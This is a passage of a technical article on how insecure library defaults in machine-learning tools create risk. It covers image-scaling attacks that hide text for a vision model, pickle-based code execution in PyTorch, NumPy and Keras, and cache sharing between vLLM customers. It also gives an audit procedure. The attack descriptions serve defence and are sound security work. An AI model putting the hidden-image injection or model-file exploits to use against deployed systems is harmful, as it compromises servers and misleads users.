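A developer who uses a high-level library may not know which imaging library shrinks the pictures. Keras' `resize` function, for example, like TensorFlow's, does not apply anti-aliasing by default, whereas torchvision can pass pictures to Pillow, which does. Two programs that each call "resize" once can therefore offer very different protection against hidden images, although neither developer chose this.

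Husky AI, a small practice application for recognising husky dogs, was protected from an image-scaling attack by accident. Its developer, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, learned about such attacks in 2020 and tried one on the application. He hid a husky in another picture, and the husky appeared when he shrank that picture to 128 × 128 pixels with OpenCV's default settings. The attack failed with Husky AI's own settings because the application used Pillow instead.

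In Embrace The Red's *Machine Learning Attack Series*, the developer explains that an early version of his program used OpenCV with its defaults. He later changed libraries for a reason he no longer remembered, and wrote that he "got lucky", because he didn't know the change also removed the vulnerability. If he had switched to Pillow 6.0, which had a weaker default, the change might not have protected the program.

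Serving engines add another layer of settings, over which operators have more control than customers do. SGLang's `SGLANG_RESIZE_RESAMPLE` setting selects the resizing method. It is blank by default, which presumably leaves the choice to each model's preprocessing code. In vLLM, an operator can set image-processing options for the whole server, but the server rejects such options in individual requests unless the operator allows them. This restriction is sensible because a hostile customer could choose options that use up the server's memory, but it also means that a cautious customer who uploads a receipt normally can't ask for a safer method of shrinking it.

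Inheritance of this kind isn't limited to images, since TensorFlow Federated gets its predictable noise from TensorFlow Privacy.

### Installation guides and practice code

Example code can undo a safe default. According to *Three RCEs in SGLang*, published by the security company Antiproof in May 2026, SGLang's server listens by default only on 127.0.0.1, an address other machines can't connect to. But every serving example in the official installation guide included `--host 0.0.0.0`, which makes the server listen on all network interfaces. The examples covered Docker, SkyPilot and Amazon's SageMaker, so most newcomers probably started from one of them.

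The change lets a server in a container accept connections from outside the container, which it must do to be useful. But SGLang used the same address for an internal socket in its image and video software, and that socket loaded messages with pickle. An operator who copied the example to make the public interface reachable also exposed the internal socket. Antiproof describes a similar problem with an option that lets customers send small programs to influence how the model chooses tokens. SGLang leaves the option off by default, but its documentation recommended turning it on for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4. With the option on, anyone who could send a prompt could run code on the server.

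Habits from practice code may also spread to finished products. In 2023, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the security of AI systems, examined about 140 GB of public code from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. The team focused on roughly 3.5 million Python files and notebooks that people had run between April 2020 and August 2023. It checked some of the code by hand and the rest with two programs. TruffleHog looked for passwords and access keys that still worked, and Semgrep compared the code with 162 rules for risky patterns.

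The main findings were:

- More than 140 different working keys for services such as OpenAI and Amazon Web Services appeared in plain text.
- Programmers imported pickle almost 5,000 times and ONNX, a safer format for storing models, nine times.
- The team identified over 45,000 places where code loaded pickle files through the libraries pandas, joblib or NumPy.
- None of the code imported any of four common tools for testing models against adversarial examples. Privacy methods were almost as rare, with a single import of the differential privacy library PyDP.

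A secure default doesn't help much once the code that disables it becomes standard. In one of the examples, a programmer loads every file in a folder with NumPy and the option `allow_pickle=True`. NumPy has refused to load pickled objects by default since 2019, so the programmer had turned this protection off, perhaps after seeing the option in an error message or someone else's notebook.

The counts are weak evidence of how many of these programs an attacker could have exploited. Kaggle stores successive versions of the same notebook, which can inflate the counts, and the results depend on which patterns the tools can detect. Competitors also work in temporary environments with files that Kaggle usually provides. NVIDIA found no case of someone loading a model or object from a source that an attacker could easily take over. The team suspected that researchers took fewer precautions because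 they didn't consider themselves targets.

NVIDIA inferred the link between Kaggle notebooks and products from the way programmers work, without tracing any notebook into a product. It wrote that people reuse code, that they form habits during research and that "defaults are sticky". A second analysis, of more than 300 highly ranked machine-learning projects on GitHub, gives this some support. The team had expected these projects to be more secure because they more often contain finished software, but it found the same range of problems.

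### Documented behaviour or vulnerability?

PyTorch's policy is public and unusually frank, yet people keep reporting the behaviour it describes as a new discovery. One report, which became CVE-2024-48063, concerns RemoteModule, a feature for running part of a model on another machine. According to the report, PyTorch up to version 2.4.1 will run code that an attacker sends to it. Tenable's entry includes a note that multiple parties dispute the report because this is "intended behavior in PyTorch distributed computing".

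A second report, GHSA-4vmg-rw8f-92f9, described the same kind of attack on PyTorch's RPC framework, which lets one process call functions in another. *Withdrawn Advisory*, a copy of the entry published by the security company Corgea, lists a severity of 9.8 and includes a notice that the advisory was later withdrawn because it described "known functionality".

Reporters and maintainers agree about what the software does but disagree about who should be able to connect to it. The reporters assume an attacker can reach the service, and under that assumption a score of 9.8 is reasonable. The maintainers assume it runs on a private network where every machine belongs to the same owner.

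The maintainers have a good case. An RPC framework exists to run work on request, so an attacker who can send requests hasn't broken anything. Many clusters are on closed networks, where encryption would slow every exchange for little benefit. The maintainers also told users plainly what not to do. Under PyTorch's policy, nothing covered by its advice on secure use counts as a vulnerability, and TensorFlow's developers accept a report only if the problem occurs in a use they have described as safe. Without such rules, volunteers and company engineers would have to keep answering reports about behaviour they don't plan to change.

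Treating the behaviour as a vulnerability can also mislead users. In a forum thread called *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a developer upgraded from PyTorch 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 after a security scanner flagged the RPC framework, but the alert remained. No upgrade could have fixed the problem, because the maintainers did not consider it a fault. A reply pointed to another CVE entry that had since been rejected. The developer needed to know whether the program used the distributed features and, if so, who could reach them. UCSF IT, the technology office of a university in San Francisco, passed on a report about the same framework, describing the issue as a "critical vulnerability" that could expose sensitive AI data.

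But withdrawing an advisory removes a warning from the place where many administrators look. Scanners work from lists of known vulnerabilities, so they may miss a documented danger that nobody counts as one. The warning then remains only in PyTorch's policy and in the guides of projects that repeat it, such as vLLM. A hospital that buys an assistant built on vLLM has little reason to read either.

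The trusted-network argument justifies PyTorch's choice to leave out encryption, which takes processing time, but not its choice to listen on every network interface. Restricting a program to one address doesn't slow it down, and an operator with a private network needs a way to keep the service on it. vLLM's operators had specified such an address, but PyTorch's default still opened the port to other networks.

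## How can developers find risky defaults and change them?

Since vulnerability scanners can miss risky defaults, developers have to look for such settings themselves. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. List the libraries and versions that are actually deployed, and record the settings in force, including those nobody chose.
2. For each setting, ask who controls the input, who shares the machine and which guarantee depends on the setting.
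3. Measure what the safer setting costs on the real workload.
4. Set the chosen value explicitly, and add a test that fails if an upgrade changes it.

Suppose a small company runs a chat service for 40 business customers, all on the same vLLM servers. The customers' staff ask questions and upload pictures such as receipts. The company used Opacus to fine-tune its model (train an existing model further) on customer records, and has promised its customers differential privacy.

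### Recording what is running

Running `pip freeze` inside the deployed container lists its Python packages and their versions. Other programs produce a software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory that can also cover operating-system packages.

Such lists show which packages are present, but not which ones the program uses. According to vLLM's security guide, a standard installation includes the BLAKE3 package, but the engine loads it only if the operator keeps BLAKE3 as the hash function for images. An inventory of package names may also leave out the copy of the encryption library OpenSSL inside `opencv-python-headless`, and updating the server's OpenSSL won't replace that copy. The company should also record each file's checksum. PyPI's page for vLLM 0.33.0, the newest release, provides checksums but no provenance data, so a matching checksum confirms that two servers have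 the same file, but not how it was built.

The settings are harder to collect because the "non-default args" line in vLLM's start-up log lists only what someone has set. A Chinese-language forum thread about rebuilding a start command from the log, *如何通过vllm的日志信息,组装vllm serve指令*, shows a line that includes the block size and prefix caching only because the operator had specified both.

The server's metrics fill part of this gap. *Support vllm:cache_config_info* (markmc, 2025) added a metric that publishes the cache configuration so that operators can compare servers. vLLM's current source code copies every cache setting into this metric, including those left at their defaults. The metric also records whether the operator specified the block size.

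Comparing old and new defaults can reveal changes that affect security. markmc's sample output from February 2025 has blocks of 16 tokens and prefix caching off, while today's defaults are 64 tokens and caching on. An operator who upgraded without setting either value began to share cached work between customers, although the larger blocks made free text harder to guess.

The metric covers only the cache. vLLM returns a more detailed configuration at `/server_info`, but only in development mode, which also lets callers run arbitrary functions on the engine. The company should use that mode only on an isolated test copy, started with the same command and configuration file as the real server.

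Hosting platforms can add their own settings. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. vLLM arguments reference* describes a template in OpenShift AI 3.4 that turns off the access log, which records requests, because frequent health checks could otherwise overload the infrastructure. The template puts this option in the container's start command, not its argument list, so developers who check only the arguments will miss it. They can find it by listing the running processes with their full commands.

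In PyTorch, `torch.__config__.show()` prints the compiler options and libraries used to build the installed version, and `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_tf32` shows whether matrix products may use TF32. Developers should check these values in the environment that runs the model, with the same packages loaded, because NVIDIA's container can change the arithmetic, and so can packages compiled with fast math.

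An audit record can leak secrets. Before v0.29.0, vLLM's start-up logs could include API keys and Hugging Face access tokens, so anyone who saves logs from an older server should check them for secrets first.

### Searching the code

Static analysis tools look for risky patterns in source code without running it. Semgrep, which NVIDIA used on Kaggle notebooks, is free to run on one's own computer. Trail of Bits has published rules for Semgrep, and its *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* lists the first 11 for machine learning, which date from 2022. Five flag functions that can run code hidden in the data they load, mostly through pickle. Another flags code that doesn't use pinned memory, which mainly speeds up transfers to a GPU.

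The rule for NumPy, for example, looks for calls to `numpy.load` with `allow_pickle` set to `True`. It also catches any positive whole number in that setting, because Python treats those numbers as true, so `allow_pickle=1` has the same effect.

None of the 11 rules covers image resizing, cache hashing, salts or secure noise, so the company could pass all of them without checking any of those settings. One rule, Trail of Bits' *numpy-in-pytorch-datasets*, could give false reassurance about noise. It falls under the official category "Use of Insufficiently Random Values" and concerns a bug in which several data-loading processes start with the same random state and so alter their training pictures identically. The suggested fix is to use the generators built into Python and PyTorch. That prevents the repeated alterations, but on a CPU both generators use the Mersenne Twister, which is unsuitable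 for private noise.

Searching for a default is awkward because a default is something the programmer didn't write. A rule has to find calls in which the safe option is missing. Semgrep can do this, and for Opacus the company could write:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: opacus-without-secure-mode
    patterns:
      - pattern: opacus.PrivacyEngine(...)
      - pattern-not: opacus.PrivacyEngine(..., secure_mode=True, ...)
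    message: This training run uses the fast noise generator.
    languages: [python]
    severity: WARNING
```

The rule reports every use of the privacy engine that doesn't turn secure mode on. It also reports code that reads the option from a configuration file, even though that code may be safe. It won't find anything if the company's code calls another library that starts Opacus internally, unless the company scans that library too.

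CodeQL, GitHub's analysis tool, can follow data through a program, for example from a network connection to a function that loads pickle data, which would help find flaws like the ones copied between serving engines. But neither tool can check what an operator types when starting a server. In the vLLM flaw involving `--kv-ip`, the source code contained the private address that the developers intended, and the fault lay in how PyTorch used it. Listing the server's open ports would have revealed the problem much sooner than searching vLLM's code.

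Semgrep can also read configuration files. Trail of Bits' *30 new Semgrep rules* (2024) includes a rule that checks files for Docker Compose, a tool for starting containers, and reports any service whose port is open on all network interfaces. Trail of Bits' *semgrep-rules* recommends running such checks automatically whenever someone changes the code.

*lintML* checks PyTorch training code and notebooks, using Semgrep and a search for passwords and keys. Its makers kept the number of rules small so that researchers wouldn't learn to ignore the warnings, and they expect most runs to produce no alerts. An empty report is therefore weak evidence that the defaults are safe. The README listed a check for insecure services as unfinished.

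Tools that examine a running program have blind spots too. DeltaSiege, for instance, could not distinguish Opacus' secure generator from its fast one.

### Resizing and the training data

The company's customers control the pictures, and an employee may upload a receipt that came from a stranger. The model answers questions about the pictures, so hidden text could change its answers. The audit therefore has to establish how much the system shrinks each picture and which method it uses.

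Many models come with a `preprocessor_config.json` file, in which an entry such as `"resample": 3` selects bicubic scaling in Pillow's numbering. Other code may resize the image with a different library, so it is more reliable to save the small image that the model receives and look at it, preferably using a test picture from Anamorpher as the input.

Operators often limit image size to save GPU time. The server in the forum thread had `max_pixels` set to 262,144 (512 × 512). At that limit, a 4,000 × 4,000 pixel image of a receipt would shrink by a factor of 7.8 on each side, and a fixed bilinear kernel would use at most (2/7.8)², or about 6.6%, of the original pixels. A higher limit reduces the shrinking but uses more GPU time. The company sets the limit for all its customers, who normally can't change image options themselves.

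Changing the resizing method only on the server can make the model's answers worse. Suppose the company's training script shrank receipts with OpenCV's default method because it was fast, and the server then switches to anti-aliasing. The model would receive smoother images than the ones it was trained on. A similar mismatch may explain why accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points in Lohn's tests.

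To check for such a mismatch, the company can run the same test pictures through the training code and the server's code, then compare the resulting pixels and the model's answers. A few dozen pictures of receipts aren't enough. Even with 100 pictures and a true accuracy of 87%, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by about three percentage points, so a two-point loss could go unnoticed. With 1,000 pictures, the typical shift is about one point. Using the same pictures for both methods reduces the uncertainty further.

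If the methods differ, changing the server to match the old training code would restore accuracy but also bring back the weaker method. It is better to use anti-aliasing in both places the next time the company trains the model. Anti-aliasing still won't stop text built into a picture's texture, so an assistant that can send emails or change records should ask the user before doing either.

### Hashing and isolating the cache

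The servers' cache metric should show `sha256` as the hash function. If it does, the company has nothing to change, but it may be tempted to switch to xxHash. That option is also available in Red Hat's commercial edition of vLLM, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 2. Version 3.3.0 release notes*.

Using Python's built-in function instead of SHA-256 would save very little time. Based on the slower of the two published benchmarks, SHA-256 takes about 0.3 milliseconds longer for a prompt of 2,119 tokens, and probably less with today's larger blocks. Even when the whole prompt is cached, this adds under 1% to the 32.8 milliseconds Addagada measured before the first token. Strangers share the servers and can choose their own prompts, so the time saved isn't worth the risk.

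Cache isolation is a more difficult decision. Suppose every request begins with the company's own 2,119-token instructions, and the hardware performs like Addagada's. Reusing those instructions saves about 117 milliseconds. If each customer has a separate salt, the server must process the instructions once per customer. The average cost depends on how long each copy stays in memory:

- If a customer sends 200 requests a day and the copy survives all day, only the first request is slower. The average delay is 117/200, or about 0.6 milliseconds.
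- If other prompts push the copy out before each new request, every request takes 117 milliseconds longer.

At one megabyte per token, the 40 copies would need about 85 GB, more than an 80 GB A100 can hold. A newer model that needs a tenth as much memory would use 8.5 GB, which may be acceptable.

This range is too wide to base a decision on, so the company should measure the slowdown on its own traffic. It can replay a day of typical traffic on a test server, once with a shared cache and once with a salt for each customer, and compare the median time to first token and the slowest 5% of requests. Each run has to start with an empty cache, or work left over from the first run will speed up the second. Since v0.29.0, vLLM's own benchmark program has warned about leftover cached work in tests with random prompts. Random prompts would also hide the slowdown from salts, because they have no shared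 beginnings for the cache to reuse.

The salts protect customers from one another only if each customer has a different one. If a developer put one secret value in the configuration file and attached it to every request, an automated check for salts might pass, but all 40 customers would still share one cache. vLLM recommends random values of about 256 bits and advises against user names or account numbers, which other customers could guess.

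The salts should come from a gateway, a program in front of vLLM that identifies the logged-in customer. The gateway should replace any salt the customer supplies, and remove the customer's own picture identifiers or make them unique to that customer, so that different customers' pictures don't get mixed up. Even with these precautions, vLLM's developers don't regard salts as full isolation, because the requests still run in the same process. They recommend a dedicated vLLM instance for a customer who needs stronger separation, such as a hospital.

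The company can test its isolation directly with the counter of cache hits that vLLM includes in its metrics:

1. On a quiet test server, send a long random text through one customer's account, then send it again. The number of hits should rise the second time, which confirms that caching and the counter both work.
2. Send the same text through another customer's account. The number of hits should not rise.
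3. Repeat both steps with a message that contains a picture.

The third step is reasonable. The fixes in *v0.29.0* include one for forwarding the salt with "content parts", the format that combines text and pictures in one message. This suggests that earlier versions dropped the salt from some requests before they reached the engine.

Customers should not be able to read these counters, because anyone who sees the number of hits might learn whether a guess was right without timing anything. vLLM's API key does not protect the metrics page.

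### Noise and reproducible training

The privacy promise depends on the noise added during the company's fine-tuning run. If nobody set `secure_mode=True`, Opacus generated that noise with PyTorch's fast generator. The urgency of fixing this depends on what outsiders can see. An attacker has little chance of subtracting the noise here, because Opacus takes its default seed from the operating system and customers receive only the finished model's answers. The risk would be more serious if the company had published the model's weights along with a training script containing a fixed seed.

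The company can keep fixed seeds for its private trial runs so that it can repeat them exactly. For the model it releases, it should use secure mode without a fixed seed.

Retraining immediately could do more harm than good. Customers have already used the first model, so a second model trained on the same records reveals additional information. In the simplest calculation, the models' ε values are added, so two models with ε = 1.1 each have a total of 2.2. Including someone's record could then multiply the probability of an outcome by about nine instead of three. The company would do better to turn on secure mode for its next planned release.

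The company should first measure the slowdown on a short run. If training slows by 16.5%, as it did with RNGGuard, a ten-hour run will take about 100 minutes more. Building the outdated torchcsprng package from source may take more working time than that. If the secure generator isn't available, the training script should stop. If it catches the error and continues with the fast generator, the company will have made a promise it can't support.

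Turning on a deterministic mode can make a working program fail. After a developer calls `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, PyTorch uses repeatable versions of its operations where they exist and stops with an error where they don't. Developers can have PyTorch issue a warning instead, but then the run may not be repeatable. They can catch these errors early by trying the mode in a test run before relying on it.

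vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, which aims to give the same answer however many other requests the server is processing. Its cost is changing quickly. The notes for *v0.29.0* report that tuning made some of its calculations about three times as fast on two types of GPU, and cut total delay by 33.6% on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Older estimates of the slowdown, such as Morph's 34%, may therefore be too high for a current version. The company could use the mode on a test server to investigate a harmful answer, and leave it off for ordinary requests.

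### Open ports and links to pictures

On a Linux server, the command `ss -ltnp` lists the ports on which programs accept connections. An address of `0.0.0.0` or `*` means that a program listens on every network interface. Developers should also scan the server from another machine, using a tool such as nmap, to see which of these ports an outsider can reach through the firewall.

nmap has a default that favours speed, too. It tries only the 1,000 most common ports out of 65,535, so it will probably miss 14579 and 29500, which vLLM uses by default for transferring cached work and coordinating several engines. The option `-p-` makes it scan every TCP port. Even a full scan describes only the moment when it ran, so the company should repeat it while the model is answering requests, and again after each upgrade.

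In this example, only the gateway should accept connections from the internet, and only the gateway should be able to reach vLLM's API server. The company can then permit the few addresses its chat service needs.

If a service accepts pictures, a customer can send a link instead of uploading a file, and vLLM will download the picture. According to vLLM's documentation, without a list of permitted domains, an attacker could send a link that points to an internal service, including the address where cloud providers keep a server's access credentials. The company can list the permitted domains with `--allowed-media-domains` and turn off redirects so that a permitted site can't forward the server to a forbidden one. If customers only upload files, the gateway can reject all links.

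Developers can also check the default limits. By default, vLLM allows up to 16,384 alternative answers per request. The security guide suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for a public service, and a chat window that displays one answer needs a limit of only 1.

### Keeping the chosen values

vLLM can read its options from a YAML file, a plain text format for settings. The company can store this file with its code, so that every change has a date and an author. It should include values that match today's defaults, such as `prefix-caching-hash-algo: sha256`. The line changes nothing now, but it will keep SHA-256 in place if a later version adopts a faster default.

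Before an upgrade, an automated test can start the new version, read `cache_config_info` and compare it with the file. The test should fail if a value is different or missing. Options that the company sets through environment variables need a separate check, because a program may ignore a misspelled or removed name. vLLM's `--fail-on-environ-validation` option is intended to stop the server if its check of these variables fails.

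A test that compares settings can't catch every change. It would have passed when vLLM made the starting value for its cache labels predictable again, because the name of the hash function stayed the same. The company still has to read the release notes and test the software's behaviour as well as its settings, as in the two-customer test of the cache.

Explicit values can also become outdated. An operator who set vLLM to use Python's built-in hash function in early 2025 would have stayed on it when vLLM made SHA-256 the default. A short comment beside each value, with the reason and the date of the last review, makes it easier to see when a choice no longer applies.

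The completed audit might look like this:

| Setting | Current default | Risk | Change | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image resizing | depends on the model's preprocessing code | the model sees text or pictures that the user doesn't | anti-aliasing in both training and serving | slower resizing; about two points of accuracy in Lohn's test without retraining |
| Cache hash | SHA-256 | xxHash might allow deliberate collisions | keep SHA-256 and set it explicitly | about 0.3 ms for 2,119 tokens |
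| Cache isolation | all customers share | customers can test guesses about each other's prompts | a secret salt for each customer, set by the gateway | 0.6 to 117 ms per request in the example |
| Picture identifiers | customers may supply their own | answers about someone else's picture | remove them or make them unique to each customer | vLLM hashes every picture it receives |
| Noise generator | `secure_mode=False` | an attacker who finds the seed could subtract the noise | secure mode for the next released model | 16.5% longer training in RNGGuard's test |
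| Internal ports | PyTorch's TCPStore listens on all interfaces | a stranger takes over the server | firewall and a private address | setup time, but hardly any processing time |
| Links to pictures | any domain | the server fetches internal data | permit only chosen domains | links to other sites stop working |

### Settings that can stay fast

If a researcher runs vLLM alone on a laptop, salts would only reduce reuse of the researcher's own cached work. The fast noise generator is fine for trial models that nobody else will see. TF32 is usually acceptable for ordinary image classifiers on any system, as long as the developer has checked their accuracy. Developers can also keep a fast resizing method if the images come from a trusted source and the training data was resized the same way.

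The server should still listen only on `127.0.0.1`, which doesn't slow it down. The researcher should also keep vLLM's cache folder private, because vLLM loads files from it without checking whether someone has altered them. Loading some of these file formats can run code.

Input may be untrustworthy even when a developer works alone or offline. A researcher who processes downloaded pictures or documents still has to consider hidden text, and xxHash is safe only if nobody hostile wrote the prompts. The guarantee in private training protects the people in the data, so if a hospital trains a model on a computer with no network connection and then publishes it, the final run needs secure noise just as much as a run on a shared server.

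## Should libraries ship the secure setting and make speed optional?

An audit protects only the company that carries it out. If libraries shipped the secure settings and let people who need speed turn them off, users who never check their settings would be safer too. But some programs that no attacker can reach would run more slowly or stop working.

### The case for secure defaults

Few users change default settings, so most run whatever the library ships. A library's maintainers can fix an insecure default once, but if they don't, thousands of developers each have to discover it and fix it themselves. The maintainers also tend to understand the risk better. vLLM's maintainers knew how the engine labelled cached work, but a company that installed vLLM to answer customers' questions had little reason to think about hash collisions.

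Users are also more likely to notice the slowdown from a secure setting than the danger of a fast one. A developer whose program runs too slowly can measure the delay, trace it to the setting and change it. But if the noise added in private training is predictable, the model still trains normally and the developer sees nothing wrong.

The people who benefit from the speed may not be the ones harmed by a security failure. With a shared cache, the operator saves GPU time, but a leak exposes a customer's secret. In private training, the people whose data is used can't see or change the library's settings. An expert who opts for speed may also put other people at risk, but at least does so deliberately.

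### The case for fast defaults

Many users face no attacker who could exploit the fast setting, and a secure default slows them down for protection they don't need. In Yan and Zhang's tests of SGLang, isolating the cache raised the median time to first token by about 45% on one model. If serving engines isolated the cache by default, a research group whose members trust each other could see a similar slowdown with no benefit.

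A library's developers know how their code works but not where it will run. For example, vLLM can't identify which customer sent a request, so the operator is better placed to decide which customers may share cached computations.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that nobody changes the default and that the secure setting costs c per installation. Without it, attackers would exploit a share p of installations and cause an average loss of L in each. If the setting prevents these attacks, it is worth its cost when

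p × L > c

If attackers would exploit one unprotected installation in 1,000, the average loss from an attack has to be more than 1,000 times the loss from the slowdown for the secure default to be worthwhile. Developers can measure the slowdown with a benchmark. vLLM's move to SHA-256 added a fraction of a percent to the time to first token on a long uncached prompt, so even a small risk justifies the change. Cache isolation can cause a very large slowdown. Estimates of how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do are mostly guesswork, because most of the known attacks took place in tests.

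Changing a default can also break working programs. Some users then put off upgrading and miss later security fixes, while others turn the protection off to get their program running again. And people who believe the new setting makes them safe may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

NumPy, PyTorch and the model server TorchServe have each replaced an insecure default with a safer one. These cases show how changing a default affects users, but they provide little evidence of how much processing time security adds, because the old defaults favoured convenience or compatibility more than speed.

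### NumPy and pickled arrays

`numpy.load` reads arrays from files. Arrays of ordinary numbers don't need pickle, but arrays of arbitrary Python objects do, and NumPy used to unpickle those automatically. A data file from a stranger could therefore run code.

NumPy's developers had discussed the problem years before they changed the default. In March 2015 they were considering an option to turn pickle off. Berg (2015), in *numpy pickling problem*, raised the idea of refusing pickles by default but had doubts about it. The developers added the option, `allow_pickle`, but left pickle on by default.

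In January 2019 the behaviour entered the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2019-6446* (2019) includes a note that third parties dispute the entry because people may have good reasons to load objects from sources they trust. Linux distributions disagreed about what to do. In February, SUSE's developers switched the default in their own NumPy package and warned in *Security update for python-numpy* (2019) that this "might break your application". Koschany, writing for Debian in *CVE-2019-6446,python-numpy*, noted that the behaviour worked as intended and that a new default might be too disruptive for older versions.

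NumPy's developers made the switch in version 1.16.3. In the release notes, they called the change backwards incompatible and gave the catalogue entry as the reason. They put it into a bug-fix release instead of waiting for a major one. That release belonged to the last series to support Python 2.7, so the change also reached people who couldn't move to a newer series. Ordinary numerical arrays loaded as before, which limited the disruption.

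The risky behaviour is still available. In 2022, Trail of Bits showed that the attack worked on newer versions if the program set `allow_pickle=True`, the same option that NVIDIA found in Kaggle notebooks. But the new default made the risk easier to find. A dangerous call used to look like any other call to `numpy.load`, but now the programmer has to set the option explicitly, and a reviewer or a tool such as Semgrep can spot it.

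### PyTorch and `weights_only`

PyTorch's `torch.load` function reads saved models and training checkpoints (snapshots from which a training run can resume), which are stored in the pickle format. With `weights_only=False`, PyTorch carries out any instructions in the file, including ones that import and call other Python functions. With `weights_only=True`, it uses its own loader, which imports nothing and calls only the functions and classes on an approved list of those needed to rebuild tensors.

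PyTorch's developers introduced the change gradually, warning users from version 2.4 and changing the default from `False` to `True` in version 2.6. mikaylagawarecki's *BC-Breaking Change*, the November 2024 announcement, mentioned a recent incident in which a ByteDance intern had attacked the training of large models, partly by inserting malicious code into checkpoints. The incident shows that even files from inside one's own organisation can be dangerous.

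The effect on existing programs depends on what the file contains:

| Contents of the file | Result with the new default |
|---|---|
| Plain tensors, stored under their names | loads as before |
| A complete model object | fails unless the developer sets `weights_only=False` |
| NumPy arrays, special kinds of tensor and other objects | may fail until the developer approves the classes and functions involved |

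For files in the last row, developers can use `safe_globals` to add items to the approved list. The error message is supposed to list the missing ones. Another tool, TorchFix, finds calls to `torch.load` that don't set the option explicitly.

Programs that had stored custom classes in their checkpoints stopped working. The image-segmentation model FastSAM, for example, failed to load because its file contained a class that wasn't on the approved list. Users proposed setting `weights_only=False` to fix this. That is defensible for a file from the model's own developers, but the line stays in the program and removes the protection from any other file the program later loads the same way.

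PyTorch's release post called the new default an "important security improvement", while mikaylagawarecki had expected only an incremental one. Some projects request the restricted loader explicitly instead of relying on the default. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, which runs models from several frameworks, has changed two of its scripts to do this. ONNX Runtime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* notes that the default is still `False` in PyTorch 2.5 and earlier, so the explicit setting also helps people who haven't upgraded.

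### TorchServe and its access tokens

TorchServe, which Amazon and Meta maintained, makes PyTorch models available over a network. In October 2023, Oligo Security reported that outsiders could take over a server that ran it with the default configuration:

1. The management interface listened on all network interfaces, although the documentation said that only programs on the same machine could reach it.
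2. The interface didn't ask for a password or key.
3. It accepted new models from any web address, and a model could contain code that the server would run.

Oligo found tens of thousands of exposed IP addresses. The faulty address setting also appeared in TorchServe's installation guide and in ready-made software images from Amazon and Google. Meta corrected the management interface's default address, but version 0.8.2 only added a warning about the open list of web addresses.

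TorchServe went further in version 0.11.1, whose release notes describe two new defaults. The server creates a file of access tokens when it starts and rejects requests that don't include the right one. It also refuses to add or delete models while running, unless the operator allows this. The developers wanted to prevent unauthorised requests and stop anyone from uploading malicious code disguised as a model. Their explanations don't mention Oligo, but the changes address the weaknesses it had reported.

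The project's instructions partly undid the first change. All three quick-start examples for language models in TorchServe's README include `--disable_token_auth`, which turns the tokens off, so a newcomer who copies one gets a server without the new protection. The developers presumably wanted to keep the examples short. The server also still accepts models from all web addresses by default, according to PyTorch's security policy for TorchServe. The ban on adding models makes this less dangerous, but the risk returns if an operator lifts the ban.

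TorchServe's maintainers have since abandoned it. By March 2025 the project carried a "Limited Maintenance" notice. The notice doesn't include a reason, and ily666666 (2025) asked for one in *Why is TorchServe No Longer Actively Maintained?* The owners archived the code on 7 August 2025 and plan no further security patches.

A secure default doesn't replace maintenance. The release notes pair version 0.11.1 with PyTorch 2.3.0, in which `torch.load` still uses unrestricted pickle by default. An operator who keeps that combination has the access tokens but not the safer loading default that PyTorch adopted later.

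### When the safer setting fails

In April 2025, a vulnerability report showed that PyTorch's restricted loader could let an attacker run code even with `weights_only=True`. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) rates the flaw, CVE-2025-32434, as critical. Ji'an Zhou, the security researcher who found it, pointed out that people used the setting because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe.

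The flaw affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. PyTorch's developers fixed it in 2.6.0, the same release that made the restricted loader the default, so users who got the loader through the new default also got the fix. Careful users who had turned on the restricted loader in an older version were still vulnerable.

A second flaw did affect the new default, and PyTorch's developers fixed it only in version 2.10.0. PyPA Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) explains that the loader failed to check some instructions and sizes in the file. For example, a file could declare a different number of elements than it contained. Such a file could corrupt the program's memory and might let an attacker run code. Debian tracked the problem as CVE-2026-24747 in its package of PyTorch 2.6.0. Exploiting it probably takes much more skill than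 writing a malicious file for the unrestricted loader, which runs whatever code the file specifies.

The first section mentioned six previously unknown vulnerabilities in loading methods that their developers promote as secure. In *When Secure Isn't*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) report finding them by studying the source code of Keras and Skops. Skops is a library for sharing scikit-learn models. Both libraries store a model's structure as JSON, which can't run code by itself, but then convert it back into Python objects.

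| Library | How an attacker could run code | The developers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | name an ordinary Python function, such as one that runs system commands, as a layer of the model | accept only a limited set of modules |
| Keras | use Keras' own functions to turn `safe_mode` off, then load a second file | check objects more strictly and block some functions |
| Keras | use an older file format, for which Keras silently ignored `safe_mode` | apply the setting to that format too |
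| Skops | start from a harmless object and follow its attributes to dangerous functions | check the object's real type and show users which attributes the file requests |
| Skops | give a function a misleading module name that passes the check | require the correct module name |
| Skops | supply a pickle file to the tool that writes model descriptions | refuse pickle unless the user allows it |

The second Keras attack bypassed the fix for the first. When the researchers reported the third, Google's security staff declined to fix it and said they wouldn't treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary, conceding that it was "maybe a poor name". The researchers then directly contacted the Keras developers, who fixed the flaw. `safe_mode` is on by default in Keras, so these flaws affected people who relied on the default as well as those who had deliberately asked for protection.

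The team also uploaded its attack files to Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, with the company's permission. The site labelled two of the three Skops files "Safe", although none of its scanners supported the Skops format. It labelled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" when they contained a custom function.

To find out how such names and labels affect people, Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 practitioners who had loaded or shared models. Participants saw short programs and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running them. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about security.

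| Setting | Average comfort | Participants worried about malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

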